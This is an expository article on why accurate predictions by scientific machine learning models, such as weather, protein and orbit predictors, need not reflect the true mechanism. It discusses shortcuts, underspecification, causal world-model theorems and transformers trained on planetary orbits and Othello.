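# Accurate prediction without the right mechanism in scientific machine learning models

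## What it means to predict correctly by the wrong route

Scientific machine learning uses models fitted to data, mostly neural networks, to predict the outcomes of natural processes, such as the weather in five days, the shape of a protein, or the flow of a fluid through a pipe. In several fields these models now match or beat older methods. But accuracy alone does not show that a model represents the process behind the data, because there is often more than one way to reach the right answer.

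The classic example comes from astronomy. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and that the length of a planet's year, $T$, depends on the size of its orbit, $a$, through the rule $T^2 = k a^3$. Kepler had to take the number $k$ from observation. Isaac Newton later derived the same ellipses from laws of motion and gravity, and his derivation shows that $k = 4\pi^2/GM$, where $M$ is the mass of the sun and $G$ is the gravitational constant. The two accounts predict practically the same positions for the actual planets. But if the sun had twice its mass, Newton's formula would give a planet at the Earth's distance a year of about 258 days, while Kepler's rule, with its old value of $k$, would still give 365. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) notes that Kepler's model was nearly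 perfect at predicting orbits but could not explain them, and was no help with any other problem.

A mechanism is the process that produces the data, described well enough to say what would happen if someone changed part of it. Newton's account describes a mechanism in this sense, but Kepler's does not.

### Clever Hans and the idea of a shortcut

In the early 1900s a German horse named Hans became famous for answering arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported in *Clever Hans* that the horse tapped out the number on a card correctly in 98% of trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% when nobody present had seen the card. Hans was watching the questioner, whose head jerked slightly and involuntarily upward once the taps reached the right number.

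The horse did answer correctly, and it did so reliably under the usual conditions of a show. Pfungst exposed the source of its success by keeping the task the same but using questioners who did not know the answer.

Machine learning researchers say that a model that predicts correctly by the wrong route has learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularized the term in the field. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its smallest example, a network is trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or position.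 The network learned the position rule. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing once the researchers broke the link between object and position.

The usual way of testing a model could not have caught this shortcut. Researchers shuffle their data, train on one part and test on the rest, so the test cases come from the training distribution, with the same range and frequency of cases as the training examples. Any pattern that holds in one part also holds in the other. Researchers need out-of-distribution cases, which fall outside that range, to distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule.

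### What goes into the models and what comes out

A machine learning weather model takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts its state some hours later. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, is a typical example. It takes two snapshots of the globe, one from the present and one from six hours earlier, and predicts the snapshot six hours ahead. Each snapshot has about a million grid points, roughly 28 kilometres apart at the equator. Every point has 227 numbers, which cover quantities such as temperature, wind and humidity at 37 levels of the atmosphere, plus five surface quantities. For a ten-day forecast, the program repeats this step forty times, feeding its own output back in. In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) fitted the network's 36.7 million parameters to the weather of 1979 to 2017 by reducing the squared difference between predicted and recorded states. The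 network does not solve the equations of motion used in conventional forecasts, but it beat the best conventional system of the time on 90% of 1,380 measures.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a model of its own, AIFS, operationally since February 2025, also in six-hour steps. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) introduces a newer variant for forecasts up to six weeks ahead, which moves forward 24 hours at a time. It reaches the sixth week in only about 40 steps, which limits the build-up of errors from one step to the next.

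The "recorded states" are partly reconstructed, because nobody has measured the whole atmosphere at once. The usual training set for these models, ERA5, is a reanalysis, in which a physics model fills the gaps between past observations. It covers the globe hour by hour from 1940 onwards at a resolution of 31 kilometres, and according to ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026), most of the AI weather models now available trained on it. A network trained on ERA5 therefore learns partly from the output of ECMWF's physics model, including its errors. *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, by Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, reports that instruments recorded a gust of 40.6 metres per second as the windstorm Egon neared the French coast in January 2017, while the strongest gust was 32.7 in ERA5 and 38.7 in its successor, ERA6. ECMWF expects to publish the first ERA6 data towards the end of 2027. Lam and colleagues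 left rainfall out of their scoring of GraphCast because of known biases in ERA5's rainfall data.

Protein structure predictors work out the shape that a protein's chain of amino acids folds into. AlphaFold 2, also from Google DeepMind, takes in the chain's sequence and a table of related sequences, and outputs three-dimensional coordinates for every atom except hydrogen. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* reported that the model's predictions rivalled experimental structures in most cases in a blind contest. AlphaFold 3 is a co-folding model, which means it predicts the joint structure of a protein and whatever is bound to it. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* lists the molecules and ions that can be bound as other proteins, small molecules, ions, and nucleic acids such as DNA.

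The table of related sequences is called a multiple sequence alignment. Each row is a version of the protein, often from another species, and each column is a corresponding position in the chain. The alignment is useful because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together, as *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* mentions in passing. If two columns vary together, the two positions are probably close in space, however far apart they are along the chain. These matched mutations are good evolutionary evidence about shape, but they result from the contact and do not hold the protein together. A predictor could in principle use the alignment to place two amino acids side by side without representing the forces between them. AlphaFold 3 still uses the alignment but relies on it less.

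A surrogate is a trained model that stands in for a physics-based calculation or an experiment, usually because the original is slow or expensive. For a fluid, the input might be the velocity and pressure at each point of a grid, and the output the same quantities a moment later. Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, write the general form as

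$$\hat{x}_{t+\Delta t} = f_\theta(\hat{x}_t),$$

where $\hat{x}_t$ is the model's version of the state at time $t$ and $f_\theta$ is a network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Training looks for the parameters that make the average error over known pairs of successive states as small as possible. AI weather models fit the same description. A surrogate trained on the output of a simulator has one advantage for anyone who wants to know what it learned: the simulator's code spells out the mechanism, so a researcher can change a term in the code, run it again and see whether the surrogate follows.

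Lassen and colleagues point out that training a model for predictive accuracy rewards any relationship that improves prediction on the training distribution, whether that is a known physical process, a regularity nobody had noticed, or a shortcut. The model therefore need not learn the mechanism.

### Four meanings of "the wrong mechanism"

To say that a model has the wrong mechanism can mean several things, and they do not carry the same risks.

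A model that predicts correctly by the wrong route may have memorised its training data, reproducing stored examples instead of working out the answer from the input. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to a student who learns a history chapter by rote and may well get a better mark than a classmate who tried to understand it, because a multiple-choice exam tests little beyond the chapter. A memorising model's prediction is about as good as its nearest stored example, so the model can be useful where new cases closely resemble old ones. But a test set full of near-copies of the training data makes it look far more capable than it is.

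Relying on a confounder, a factor linked to both the input and the answer, is worse. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible in the image, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's rate of pneumonia. Collecting more scans from the same hospitals would not have fixed this. Even a correct answer carried little information about the patient's lungs, though a doctor would interpret it as a finding about them. In materials science, Jablonka (2026) found in *Clever Materials* that the description of a material can reveal who published it.

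Kepler's ellipse is a true regularity but not the governing law. It holds for planets Kepler never saw, so it is not a fluke of his data. A model that has found such a regularity can forecast a system for as long as the system stays undisturbed. It fails when someone intervenes on the system or asks a question the regularity does not cover. Vafa and colleagues, for example, took a network that predicted orbits well and asked it for the forces on the planets, and its answers were nonsense.

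A model may also have the correct dynamics of a simplified system. Coarse-graining means leaving out small or fast scales, or some of the variables, and every weather model does it, including physics-based ones. The small version of GraphCast uses a grid of one degree, or about 110 kilometres at the equator. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), which uses this version, notes that the model does not resolve mesoscale processes (those between the size of a single cloud and that of a large storm system), and limits its conclusions to larger scales. A coarse grid does not prove that the dynamics on it are right. If they are, the model should respond correctly to changes at the scales it keeps, and its users can often predict where it will go wrong. Physicists make such simplifications all the time, so it is debatable whether this route should be called "wrong".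 The omissions can still matter, because in a chaotic system small-scale events eventually alter the large-scale ones.

An ellipse that describes a planet's orbit is technically a shortcut too, because it works only until conditions change. But grouping it with the metal token on an X-ray would hide a large difference in how far a user can trust each of them. Different tests are also needed to expose them, since a confounder like the token fails on scans from a new hospital, while the ellipse still holds for a new planet and would fail only if the sun changed. Most of the documented cases in weather, chemistry and biology fit these distinctions, though not always cleanly, because one network can memorise some of its cases and follow a real regularity in others.

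### State accuracy, physical consistency and dynamical fidelity

For models that predict how a system evolves, Lassen and colleagues separate three properties that are easy to run together.

State accuracy is how close the predicted state is to the real one at a given time. The common measure is the root mean square error, $\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2}$, taken over all $n$ points. A forecast that puts a sharp storm in the wrong place is penalized twice, once for the storm that did not come and once for the one it missed. A model can therefore lower its error by blurring the storm, although no real atmosphere looks like the blurred map. Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast's forecasts become blurrier at longer range for this kind of reason.

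A model is physically consistent if its output obeys chosen physical rules, such as the conservation of energy. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS Single 1.1.0*, report crude violations in an earlier version of ECMWF's model, which often forecast negative amounts of rain. It also forecast more convective rain (the part that comes from rising columns of warm air) than total rain. They made both errors impossible by adding a final layer to the network that sets negative rainfall to zero and computes convective rain as a fraction, between 0 and 1, of the total. Rain forecasts also improved, by up to 12% on one measure. Moldovan and colleagues did not address the conservation of mass or energy.

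A model has dynamical fidelity if its state evolves as the real system's does, which requires more than accuracy in single states. Lassen and colleagues show that physical consistency does not guarantee it. The true dynamics can be written as $\dot{x} = F(x)$, where $F$ gives the rate of change in every state, and each physical rule as a condition $Q_j[F] = 0$. A complete set of these conditions would determine $F$, but in practice researchers can test only some of them, and many other dynamics may satisfy those too. Each further rule can exclude some of these alternatives, but the rest may still be far from the truth. For example, if the sun's pull fell off with the cube of the distance instead of the square, a planet would still conserve its energy and angular momentum exactly, but it would eventually fall into the sun or fly off into space unless its orbit were a perfect circle.

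Researchers generally cannot test directly whether a model reproduces all of a system's dynamics. They can choose a particular process, compute the same diagnostic from the model's trajectory and from the real one, and compare the two. In the winter stratosphere, for example, they can check whether a given amount of wave activity rising from below leads to the same later change in the circulation around the pole in the model as in the ERA5 reanalysis. A match is evidence that the model represents that process correctly, but the model may still get other processes wrong.

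## Why accuracy does not determine the mechanism

Training searches a large family of models for one with a small average error on the data, and usually many models qualify. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts his example of two statisticians who fit different models to the same data. The models "give different pictures of nature's mechanism", and a good fit does not show which picture is right.

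The formal version fixes a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ and collects every model whose error comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best:

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : R(h) \le \inf_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} R(h') + \varepsilon\},$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the family and $R(h)$ is the average error of model $h$. Members of this Rashomon set can disagree on individual cases, as *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) points out. Two yes-or-no classifiers that each get 5% of cases wrong may err on different cases, and then they contradict each other on 10% of them.

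### Underspecification in practice

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models can behave very differently on data from other distributions, and the procedure picks one of them more or less arbitrarily.

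The simplest case D'Amour and colleagues give is a simulated epidemic. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, almost everybody is still susceptible, so the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts therefore determine this difference, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. An infectious period of ten days with $\beta = 0.2$ gives a growth rate of 0.1 per day, and so does a period of two days with $\beta = 0.6$. But the same equations predict that 15% of the population will be infected at the peak if the period is ten days, and 1.5% if it is two. In their simulation, two fits that matched the early data identically predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. The fit depended on the value of $D$ at which the search started. The model had exactly the right equations and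 lacked only the data to determine their parameters.

The same thing happens with real data. Many genetic variants are so strongly correlated with another variant that either one can predict a trait about equally well, even if only one of them affects it. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection of variants from the correlated groups. All of them performed about equally well on British test subjects. Their performance varied far more on subjects from other backgrounds, and was barely correlated with their performance on the British subjects (rank correlation 0.135). The team also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. All of them were about 75.9% accurate on ordinary test images, but their performance under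 changed conditions depended on the seed.

Some shortcuts arise differently. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. These marks reflect the doctor's opinion, so a model that ignored them would probably score worse on the usual test. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, a model with the right structure would be as accurate as the others, so its accuracy would not distinguish it from them.

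### A planet whose sun loses half its mass

Suppose a planet circles its sun at distance 1 with speed 1, in units where $GM = 1$, so its year is $2\pi$. One predictor computes the planet's path step by step from Newton's law, $\ddot{\mathbf{r}} = -GM\,\mathbf{r}/r^3$. Another fits a circle to the planet's past positions and continues the motion around it. Apart from rounding, both are exactly right as long as nothing changes, so watching this planet for longer will not distinguish them.

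Now halve the sun's mass. The planet's speed is still 1, but the speed it needs to escape has fallen to $\sqrt{2GM/r} = \sqrt{2 \times 0.5} = 1$. It therefore leaves along a parabola. If $w$ is the tangent of half the angle that the planet has swept since the change, its distance from the sun and the time elapsed are

$$r = 1 + w^2, \qquad t = 2\left(w + \tfrac{1}{3}w^3\right).$$

After a quarter of the old year, $t = \pi/2$, which gives $w \approx 0.68$ and $r \approx 1.46$. The planet has swept through 68 degrees. The curve-fitter still predicts a distance of 1 and an angle of 90 degrees because, like Kepler's rule with its old value of $k$, it does not account for the new mass.

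The curve-fitter's wrong prediction would still pass a check of the conservation laws. With the sun's mass halved, the planet's energy per unit of mass is $\tfrac{1}{2}v^2 - GM/r = 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. A planet that kept circling at speed 1 would conserve both this energy and its angular momentum. Comparing accelerations would reveal the error, because the predicted circle requires an acceleration of 1 and the sun's gravity at that distance provides only 0.5.

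A predictor could also respond to the change of mass and still have the wrong law. If the sun's pull fell off with the cube of the distance, and matched Newton's at distance 1, the planet's orbit before the change would be the same. A quarter of an original year after the change, the planet would be at 1.49, only 2% farther out than under Newton's law. After one original year, it would be at 4.55, compared with 3.72 under Newton's law. Observing a second planet, circling the original sun at distance 2, would distinguish the two laws without any intervention, because its year would be 17.8 under the inverse-square law and 25.1 under the inverse-cube law.

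### What more data can settle

A similar ambiguity arises when programs try to recover a physical equation from measurements. Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, give the example of a soliton, a single hump-shaped wave that travels without changing shape. It solves both the Korteweg–De Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water, and $u_t = -c\,u_x$, under which a wave of any shape moves at the same speed $c$. Even the most precise measurements of this soliton cannot distinguish the two equations. Measuring a second soliton of a different height would, because taller solitons travel faster under the Korteweg–De Vries equation. *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data* (2026) works out when several observed solutions are enough to determine an equation.

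Some systems produce more varied data on their own. A planet on a closed orbit keeps returning to the same states, whereas a chaotic system, such as the weather, keeps reaching new ones. *When is a System Discoverable from Data?* (2025) argues that discovery requires chaos. *Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* (2026) summarizes this result as showing that data in general reveal a system's governing equations only if the system is chaotic.

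Even a chaotic system may not visit all of its possible states during a recording. A neuron, for example, can settle at rest or fire repeatedly, depending on its starting state. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) proved that a black-box network without suitable built-in assumptions generally cannot learn a behavior that is missing from its data, however well it fits the others. If the network misses a behavior, its overall error is proportional to the volume of starting states that lead to that behavior.

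Göring and colleagues also point out that in a chaotic system even a perfect model soon makes large errors, because tiny uncertainties in the starting state grow exponentially. A large error in a long-range forecast therefore does not prove that the model has the wrong mechanism.

Some ambiguities would remain even with an infinite amount of data. Perfect observations of the planets would fix the product $GM$, but a heavy sun with weak gravity and a light sun with strong gravity produce the same orbits. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning for scientific discovery, distinguishes this problem from the Rashomon effect because more data from the same instruments would not remove it. The ambiguity does not affect the prediction for a sun of half the mass, since halving $M$ halves $GM$ whatever the two values are. But finding the sun's mass requires a different kind of experiment, such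 as Henry Cavendish's 1798 measurement of the pull between lead balls.

### How much physical checks leave open

A researcher who knows some of the physics can use it to exclude wrong models. Lassen and colleagues define a measure of how much this leaves open. Let $F$ be the true dynamics and $J$ the set of checks that the researcher has chosen, such as conservation of energy. The set $\mathfrak{F}_J$ contains every candidate $\tilde{F}$ that passes all of them. The identifiability radius is the distance from the truth to the farthest candidate, or more exactly the least upper bound of these distances:

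$$R_J(F) = \sup_{\tilde{F} \in \mathfrak{F}_J} \lVert \tilde{F} - F \rVert.$$

A radius of zero would mean that only the true dynamics pass the checks. Adding a valid check can only remove candidates from the set, so the radius cannot grow. It stays the same if the farthest candidate also passes the new check.

In suitable units, the position $q$ and momentum $p$ of a weight on a spring change at the rates $F = (p, -q)$, so the point $(q, p)$ goes round a circle once every $2\pi$. Lassen and colleagues consider a model that follows $\lambda F$ and so goes round the same circle $\lambda$ times as fast. This model conserves energy exactly, but so would a model that moves faster along one part of the circle than another. The true motion also preserves the area that a cloud of starting points covers in the plane of $q$ and $p$. Checking for this excludes the second model, because its uneven speed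 would stretch or squeeze that area. The check makes the set of candidates smaller, but every constant speed still passes and $\lambda$ can be arbitrarily large, so the radius of the set remains infinite.

Small errors of this kind add up, so with $\lambda = 1.01$ the model is on the opposite side of the circle from the real weight after 50 swings. Timing one swing would reveal the error. A model with the right period whose swings slowly shrink would pass the timing test but fail the energy test. Lassen and colleagues conclude that tests of physical rules and tests of particular processes catch different errors.

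### Accuracy under changes to the system

Accuracy is much stronger evidence of the right mechanism when it holds even after the system itself changes. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a theorem to this effect in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They describe the world as a network of variables, with an arrow from each cause to its effects and a probability for every value of a variable given its causes. An agent observes some of the variables, makes a decision, such as a prediction, and receives a score. Its regret is how far its average score falls short of the best possible average.

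Someone then intervenes on the world, for instance by fixing a variable, shifting its value, or choosing at random among several such changes. If the agent has no regret under any of these interventions, then in almost all such worlds its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the arrows and probabilities for everything that influences the score. If its regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate and may leave out weak causal links, and the error grows in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

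To see how the reconstruction works, suppose that opening a valve floods a tank with probability 0.8, and the agent earns a point for guessing correctly whether the tank will end up flooded. A researcher tells the agent that the valve will be open, but that with probability $q$ somebody will empty the tank regardless. The tank then ends up flooded with probability $0.8(1-q)$, so the best guess is "flooded" until this falls below 0.5, at $q = 0.375$. The researcher does not know the original probability, but sees the agent switch its guess at 0.375 and can calculate it as $0.5/(1-0.375) = 0.8$. Repeating this with the valve closed shows how much the valve affects flooding. The proof works backwards through the network in the same way, from the direct causes of the score to their causes and so on.

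The theorem's conditions are demanding. The agent must do well under interventions on every variable in the network, including ones it cannot observe. The best decision must depend on how the world behaves, because otherwise an agent could do well by always doing the same thing, without learning anything. The theorem also assumes that the decision does not affect the other variables that determine the score, which is true of most forecasts but not of a robot's actions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) has since extended the result to agents whose actions change their environment.

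A post on the forum LessWrong, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that the agent in the theorem learns directly which intervention has taken place, while real agents have to find out through their senses. One of the paper's two authors agreed in a comment that this is unnatural, but said it makes the agent's task easier. An agent that can do the task without this information could also do it with the information, by ignoring it, so the theorem applies to that agent too.

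### Accuracy across many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that pursue different goals in an unchanged environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P$. The agent can see the current state, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. If the agent's chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, then its choices determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each probability with

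$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of 50 steps, and at most 0.024 for goals of 1,000 steps.

The proof again relies on finding the point at which the agent's choice changes. The agent must try an action $n$ times, and its first move commits it to one of two goals: that the action leads to $s'$ at most $k$ times, or more than $k$ times. A capable agent commits to the likelier goal. If its choice switches at around $k = 30$ for 100 attempts, the probability that the action leads to $s'$ is about 0.3.

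This result depends on long goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal at goals due at the next step without its behaviour narrowing down the probabilities at all. They ran experiments in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, where the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The probabilities could still be recovered with a low average error, as long as the agents did well on average at long goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the environment.

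Success at many goals is weaker evidence that an agent has learned the right mechanism than success under many interventions. Suppose two variables, $X$ and $Y$, always change at the same moment because $X$ causes $Y$. An agent that knows how likely each pair of values is can plan perfectly for any goal without knowing which variable causes the other. But if someone takes control of $Y$, the agent needs to know whether $X$ will change too. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to altered environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

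### What the theorems imply for a tested model

These theorems are compatible with underspecification. Data from a single distribution usually fit both "$X$ causes $Y$" and "$Y$ causes $X$", so Richens and Everitt infer that no training method using only such data can guarantee low regret under interventions. A model that stays accurate under interventions must have got the causal information from somewhere else, such as training data that include interventions or assumptions built into its design. Accuracy across interventions is therefore stronger evidence of mechanism than accuracy on one distribution.

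Nobody can test every intervention, so evidence for a mechanism is a matter of degree. Halving the sun's mass rules out the curve-fitter, but after a quarter of a year it barely distinguishes the inverse-cube law from Newton's. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer changes to have learned a less complete causal model, though their theorems do not cover that case.

The theorems do not show what happens inside a model either. The LessWrong post argues that "world model" is a misleading name for something an outsider reconstructs from behaviour, using variables the outsider chose. Richens and colleagues accept that their proof does not show that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. Their method also takes the agent's goal as given. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) presents agents whose observable behaviour is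 identical although their internal representations differ. Someone who only wants reliable forecasts can ignore such differences as long as the behaviour stays the same.

Richens and Everitt cite AlphaFold as a model that predicts protein structures accurately but has not improved scientists' understanding of how proteins fold. Their theorem would imply that AlphaFold has learned a causal model of folding only if it also stayed accurate when someone changed the conditions that determine the structure.

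## Transformers trained on planetary orbits

Planetary orbits are a good test case because researchers know the true law and can simulate as many orbits as they want. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that matches Kepler's accuracy in predicting orbits also learns to represent the forces Newton used to explain them. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it.

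### A network that predicts orbits

The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems with one to ten planets each. The stars had between half and five times the sun's mass, and the orbits were shaped like those of known exoplanets. Vafa and colleagues ignored the planets' gravitational pull on each other, which is tiny compared with the star's. They recorded the planets' positions once a week in half of the systems and once every six months in the rest.

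A transformer usually works with tokens, which are numbered symbols from a fixed list. The team therefore divided the range of each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. The coordinates ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), so each interval was about two million kilometres wide. The transformer had 109 million parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens.

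The network's predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for, so 1 is a perfect score. Even 100 steps ahead, the network's mean squared error was about a thousand times lower than that of a rule that predicts each planet will stay where it was.

The task is underspecified because a network could predict the orbits without representing force. The simulated planets do not pull on each other, so every orbit is an exact ellipse, and Vafa and colleagues calculated the positions from Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. A network that worked out each planet's ellipse and period from its early positions could predict the rest.

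### The inductive bias probe

A learner with little data has to extrapolate, and its inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate in one way rather than another. A physicist who thinks in terms of masses, distances and velocities needs only a few examples to learn a new quantity that depends on them. Vafa and colleagues based a test on this idea, the inductive bias probe, which examines how a trained network extrapolates when it learns new tasks from little data.

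The simplest example is a walker on a line with five positions, who starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put. The walker cannot go left from position 1 or right from position 5. A network learns from random walks to predict the next move. The state $\phi(x)$ of a sequence of moves $x$ is the walker's final position. "Right" and "right, right, left" have the same state, because both end at position 2.

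The probe gives each of the five positions a random label, 0 or 1. It then fine-tunes the network, which means training it further on a new task, using 100 sequences and the labels of their end positions. If $D$ is this small dataset, the result is a predictor $\hat{m}_D$ that assigns a label to any sequence, including ones it has not seen. The researchers repeat this for 100 sets of random labels, starting from the same trained network each time, and compute two scores:

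$$\text{R-IB} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat{m}_D(X_i) = \hat{m}_D(X_j)\} \,\big|\, \phi(X_i) = \phi(X_j)\big],$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat{m}_D(X_i) = \hat{m}_D(X_j)\} \,\big|\, \phi(X_i) \neq \phi(X_j)\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over datasets and pairs of sequences. R-IB measures how well the network respects state, meaning how often it gives the same label to sequences that end in the same position. D-IB measures how well it distinguishes state, meaning how often it gives different labels to sequences that end in different positions. A network that gave every sequence the same label would have a perfect R-IB and the worst possible D-IB. Two different positions receive the same random label half the time, so even an ideal learner would have a D-IB of about 0.5. Vafa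 and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

For the orbits, the state consists of six numbers: the two masses, and two coordinates each for the planet's position and velocity relative to its star. The new tasks were simple functions of these numbers, and the network again saw 100 examples of each. Since the outputs were no longer just 0 or 1, the researchers measured how far apart the predictions for two points were,

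$$\hat{I}(x_i, x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat{m}_D(x_i) - \hat{m}_D(x_j))^2\big],$$

and compared this with the same quantity for an oracle, a simple model that receives the six true numbers as its input. A network that extrapolated from the Newtonian state would treat two points alike whenever the oracle did. The orbit transformer often gave similar predictions for points with very different states, and different predictions for points with nearly the same state.

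### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on the planets in our solar system. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points on the planets' orbits, and the network predicted the force at the other points poorly.

A larger test used 10,000 systems and only the strength of the force. A planet's own mass has practically no effect on its orbit, so no network could infer it from the positions. The researchers therefore supplied the true force at two points of every test orbit, which left the distance from the star as the only thing that varied. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, to the network's predictions. The search could use addition, multiplication, reciprocals, exponentials, sines and cosines, so Newton's law was well within its reach. They ran it on five random samples of 1,000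 points, each of which they call a galaxy. In the formulas it found, $m_1$ is the mass of the planet, $m_2$ the mass of the star and $r$ the distance between them:

| Sample | Formula for the predicted force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ |
| Galaxy 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)} + 1.45\right) \cdot \frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| Galaxy 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
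| Galaxy 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| Galaxy 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. By contrast, the search recovered Newton's law in all five samples when it used predictions from an oracle that estimated each force from the two known points with the most similar states. However, the oracle had an easier task because it received the masses and distances directly, while the network had to work with positions.

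Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it built a different law for each sample. But one fine-tuned network made all of these predictions, and the samples were random draws from the same test set. It seems at least as likely that the predictions followed no short formula, and that the search fitted noise differently each time. Either way, the network had not learned to use Newton's law. A second transformer, trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, did no better. The formula the search found for its predictions was $m_1/e^r$.

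### Enough of the board to list the legal moves

For the walker on a line, all of the networks predicted a legal move every time, but their scores on the same probe fell as the number of positions rose from two to five. With five positions, the transformer had an R-IB of 0.48 and a D-IB of 0.68. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

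Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them. The networks were given only lists of the squares played. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, yet its inductive bias towards the board was no better than an untrained transformer's. Its R-IB was 0.70, compared with 0.71 for the untrained transformer, and its D-IB was 0.62, compared with 0.84.

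To find out what the networks had learned instead, the researchers fine-tuned some of them to reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructed boards often had discs of the wrong colour, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true boards. The inductive bias scores were consistent with this, as the transformer was much more likely to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same moves (a D-IB of 0.46, compared with 0.63 for boards that allowed different moves). It seems to have kept enough information about the board to list the legal moves, which was all it was directly trained to do.

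D-IB is a harsh measure for Othello, though, because the probe gives unrelated labels to boards that differ by a single disc. A network could represent every square and still extrapolate from one such board to the other. Learning to predict moves clearly helped on more natural tasks. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned transformers to identify which colour had more discs, the one pretrained on games was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%.

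There is also more direct evidence that these networks represent the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on legal moves. They recovered the board from its internal activity with an ordinary probe, a simple model that reads a quantity from a network's activity without changing the network. When they altered the activity to flip a disc on this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) points out that much of a board can be guessed from who played where and when, without working out any flips. After allowing for this, it finds the best evidence for an internal board when the probe reads each disc as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white.

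*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes two ways that training can lead a network to represent squares that do not matter for the next move. Such a square may matter later in the game, when the network can reuse what it computed earlier. The network also uses the same parameters at every move, so what it learns for one move carries over to others. Rofin and colleagues traced how much each of these signals contributed during training. Probes read the squares that affected the next move more accurately, but they read the other squares better than chance too, so the network represents the rest of the board, though less reliably.

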